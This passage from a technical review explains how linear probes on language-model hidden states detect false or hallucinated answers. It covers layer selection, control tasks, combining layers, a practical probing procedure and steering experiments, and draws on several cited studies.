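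Two later papers criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that it doesn't resemble real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control task, each word always has the same tag, so the best solution is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Hidden states help a probe learn random tags when they clearly identify the word, although the control task assumes they can't. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, and selectivity can't fully separate their effects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property,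 but this criticism implies that selectivity doesn't justify that conclusion.

Control labels are more useful when they target a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will restore the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. To test this, the study shuffled the real labels among states from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between state and label. At the layers it focused on, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

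### Choosing a layer from the shape of the hidden states

Wang and colleagues trained probes on every layer of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to detect wrong answers to questions and unfaithful summaries. The best layer was always an intermediate one, but which one varied considerably with the model and the dataset, so they looked for a rule that could pick a good layer without labels.

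Their rule uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points really varies. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two. To estimate this number for one layer, Wang and colleagues collected the hidden states of many answers and measured the distance from each state to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and to its second nearest, $r_2$. If the points have intrinsic dimension $D$, the ratio of the two distances follows

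$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-D}$$

On a line, where $D = 1$, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest in half of cases. In ten dimensions, this happens in about one case in 1,000. The estimate is the value of $D$ that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

Across the layers, intrinsic dimension often peaked in the middle of the model and again, usually higher, near the end. Wang and colleagues think that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning and the later one reflects details of wording that return as the model prepares the next token. They choose the first peak, unless it is only a small bump on the way up. The rule discards a peak if the dimension climbs at every step over the following layers and ends above the peak. These invented values show how it works when it looks two layers ahead:

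| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 18 |

Layer 2 is a peak with a dimension of 12, but the rule discards it because the dimension, after dipping to 11 at layer 3, reaches 13 at layer 4. The rule keeps layer 5 because the dimension falls afterwards. Choosing the layer with the highest dimension would give layer 8 instead. In the main experiments, the rule compared each peak with the next seven layers.

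The table shows the average AUROC of the chosen layers for the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on five sets of questions and two of summaries:

| How the layer was chosen | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
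| Lowest validation loss | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |

The last row shows results for the obvious alternative, which is to train a probe on every layer and keep the probe with the lowest loss on separate validation data. The new rule did almost no better than this on questions. Its advantage was clearer on summaries, at least for Mistral, since neither method got far above chance for Llama.

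Validation loss may also be a weak baseline. A probe can rank answers well but give poorly calibrated probabilities, which raises its loss without lowering its AUROC. Choosing the layer by validation AUROC would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues didn't include that criterion. Their rule also doesn't save much work. It took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, compared with about 30 seconds to train and check a probe on each. The final probe needs labelled answers either way.

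### Why do studies of the same model find different depths?

Three studies searched the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B for the one that best reveals false answers, and each found a different layer. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave the model questions with prewritten true and false answers. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, had the model write its own answers and used GPT-4o to grade them. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, also used the model's own answers, but tested the layers before the model had written anything.

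| Study | What the probe read | Questions | Best layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Last token of a ready-made answer | TruthfulQA | 18 (64% depth) | 0.943 |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Question, probably with the answer | WebQuestions | About 20 (71%) | 0.877 |
| Roy and colleagues | Last token before the answer | TriviaQA | About 24 (85%) | 0.630 |

Bhatnagar and colleagues normally used only the question, but this curve probably includes answer tokens too, because its peak of 0.877 matches their main result with those tokens included. In two other models, the best layers were around 14 of 32 for Llama 2 7B and 28 of 35 for Gemma 3 4B.

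The timing could explain why Roy and colleagues found a later layer. Before the answer, the probe reads the position where the model is about to produce its first word, and attention brings facts to that position only in the upper layers. But Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared probes before and after the answer in three Qwen3 models, and the best layer before the answer was never higher. The table gives the median over three datasets:

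| Model | Layers | Best layer before the answer | Best layer after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 19 (68% depth) | 19 (68%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 25 (69%) | 25 (69%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 53 (83%) | 57 (89%) |

The questions made a larger difference. Before the answer, the median best depth was 58% for trivia, 69% for grade-school maths and 83% for medical multiple-choice questions. A spread this large could account for the whole gap between the three studies of Qwen2.5-7B. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting layers from the top instead of using relative depth, because the best layer was 7 to 11 layers from the end in all three models. But that distance also depended on the questions. After the answer, it was 15 layers for trivia and 3 for the medical questions.

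The best layer may also be hard to identify because its neighbours do nearly as well. In Lee and colleagues' test on TruthfulQA, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93, so a slightly different sample could have ranked any of them first. Roy and colleagues used only 500 questions, which gives an AUROC of 0.63 a standard error of about 0.026. Errors at neighbouring layers partly cancel when the layers are compared, because the questions are the same, but Roy and colleagues' figure of 85% is still the least certain of the three.

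Other studies assume which depth to probe. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, place their probe at 95% of the model's depth by default, reasoning that high layers hold rich information about meaning. They also describe an automatic search that trains probes at a few layers, estimates how well probes at the other layers would perform, and tries the most promising layer next. This saves time if probes are slow to train, but a linear probe takes about a second per layer.

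Liang and Wang also report that a neural network probe detected invented names and dates in long texts better than a linear probe, with an AUROC of 0.953 against 0.902. Their accuracy and AUROC figures for these probes are identical to four decimal places, which is unlikely for two different measures, so at least one set of figures may be wrong. Lee and colleagues, using ready-made answers, found a difference of at most 0.002 between the two types of probe.

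### Is it worth combining several layers?

If several neighbouring layers all carry the signal, combining them might work better than choosing one. Lee and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Their method, LayerMix, scores every layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing. It then trains a probe on each of the five best layers and averages their predictions. The mean AUROC over the nine combinations of model and dataset was:

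| Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.944 |
| Average of the five best layers | 0.954 |

Averaging five layers beat the best single layer by only 0.0004 to 0.0086. Most of the benefit came from using a layer other than the last, with almost two-thirds coming from just switching to the middle layer. Averaging all layers did worse than choosing the right layer because it included many weak probes.

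In Roy and colleagues' test, joining the hidden states of several layers into one long vector raised AUROC by 0.3% to 0.8%, and averaging across layers lowered it by 1.2% to 2.1%. In the master's thesis *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) trained a network to weight the layers. The network beat earlier methods on average but, like them, didn't transfer well to new benchmarks.

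It is usually worth searching all layers, but not usually worth combining them permanently. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds on one graphics processor to score every layer with 5,000 examples. In a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, storing every layer at one token position per answer takes only about 0.26 megabytes, or 1.3 gigabytes for 5,000 answers. The model computes these vectors anyway, so saving them doesn't require extra runs.

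With only a few dozen labelled answers, the measured differences between layers would mostly be noise, so the middle layer is a sensible default. Combining layers makes most sense where a small gain matters. Lee and colleagues calculate that switching from the middle layer to LayerMix reduces false alarms by 15% to 20% when the detector has to catch 90% of false answers.

### How to probe a 32-layer model

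Suppose a team has 5,000 questions with known answers and wants to detect when a 32-layer model answers wrongly. The studies above suggest the following procedure:

1. **Collect the model's own answers.** The team has the model answer every question and marks each answer as true or false. Ready-made answers are easier to get but can mislead. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues took the direction that separated ready-made true and false answers and applied it to the model's own answers. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. The team then divides the questions into 3,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for the final test.

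2. **Fix the token position.** The last token the model writes is a common choice because it can attend to everything before it. But Wang and colleagues found that Llama often kept writing after it had answered, and repeated or contradicted itself. Reading the last token of the first sentence instead improved every detection method they tried. To warn of a false answer in advance, the team would read the last token of the prompt.

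3. **Train one probe per layer.** With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and only 3,000 training answers, so it could almost always fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. A penalty on large weights limits this. For chat models, Lee and colleagues raised the mean AUROC of the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957 with a stronger penalty, which is a larger gain than they got from combining layers.

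4. **Choose the layer on the validation answers.** The best of 32 scores is partly luck. If every layer had a true AUROC of 0.80 and the errors were independent, the highest score on 1,000 answers would still be about 0.83. The validation score of the chosen layer is therefore too optimistic to report. If several neighbouring layers are nearly tied, one from the middle of the group is the safer choice.

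5. **Train control probes.** With randomly shuffled labels, AUROC on unseen answers should be close to 0.5, as it was for Lee and colleagues. A higher score would suggest that information has leaked between the training and test data. Complete shuffling can't reveal a shortcut, however, because it breaks the link between the shortcut and the labels too. If the probe might only be recognising difficult topics, the team can shuffle the labels within each topic, and the real probe should clearly beat this control. A probe that knows only the length of the answer is another useful comparison. Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 from length alone.

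6. **Test once, then try new datasets.** The team runs the chosen probe on the 1,000 test answers and then on other kinds of questions, without changing the layer or the weights. Choosing a new layer for each dataset would use labels that a deployed detector doesn't have.

Testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on often gives the most disappointing results. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third, where AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57. Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input had raised AUROC considerably on familiar data, for example from 0.762 to 0.856 for Qwen3 8B on trivia, but probes trained this way scored only between 0.52 and 0.63 on new datasets.

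Bhatnagar and colleagues had much better results with layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. Most of their probes that read only the question scored between 0.72 and 0.88 on datasets they weren't trained on. But three of the four datasets contained short factual questions, while Mrykhin and Malykh moved their probes between trivia, maths and medicine. Probes seem to transfer between similar kinds of question and may not detect falsehood in general. Lee and colleagues also found that the direction separating true from false answers in one dataset was nearly at right angles to the direction in another.

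### Can a direction that detects false answers also correct them?

A probe can show that information is readable from the residual stream even if no later layer uses it. It can also pick up something that merely tends to occur alongside the property being tested. Tenney and colleagues point out that a probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the information is absent.

One way to test whether the model uses the information is to change the hidden state and see what happens. Roy and colleagues did this in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the difference between the average hidden states for false and correct answers, and called this direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the hidden state just before the answer:

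$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

They tried pushes of one, two and three standard deviations in each direction, at the layer where the probe worked best. None of the wrong answers became correct in any model. Pushing at the last layer didn't work either.

This may mean that the model doesn't use the direction to produce its answer. But the push may also have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to change much. Even a random disturbance might turn a few near misses into correct answers, so a result of exactly zero makes a weak or misplaced push a real possibility. Reporting how many answers changed in any way would help settle which explanation is right.

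Lee and colleagues found that a similar direction did affect the model. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the hidden states towards the false side made the model less truthful on multiple-choice questions, and removing the direction made it more truthful. They compared these effects with those of ten random directions.

Both results can be right because the tasks differ. In a multiple-choice test, the correct answer is among the options, and the model only has to give it a higher probability than the others. To correct an open answer, the model has to produce the missing fact. The direction $v$ is the same for every question, so it can't contain "Seattle" for one question and "baseball" for another. If the model never learned the fact, pushing along $v$ couldn't supply it.

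Detection can still be useful without correction, but a probe then has to compete with simpler methods. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, Roy and colleagues detected wrong answers better with a confidence score, based on the probability the model gave its own words, than with a probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for the confidence score and 0.671 for the probe. For Pythia 6.9B, the gap is 0.101 in their table but 0.157 in their text. Wang and colleagues found the reverse, with an average of 0.725 for probes on Llama and 0.582 for a measure based on the model's uncertainty. Roy and colleagues had only 500 questions to train and test on, which may have weakened their probes.

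A probe can also work before the model has written anything, when there are no answer probabilities to examine, though it is less accurate then. On TriviaQA, Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.873 from the question alone and 0.940 with the answer. They suggest using the early prediction to send questions the model may get wrong to a stronger model or to one that can search for the facts, so the original model doesn't have to correct itself.
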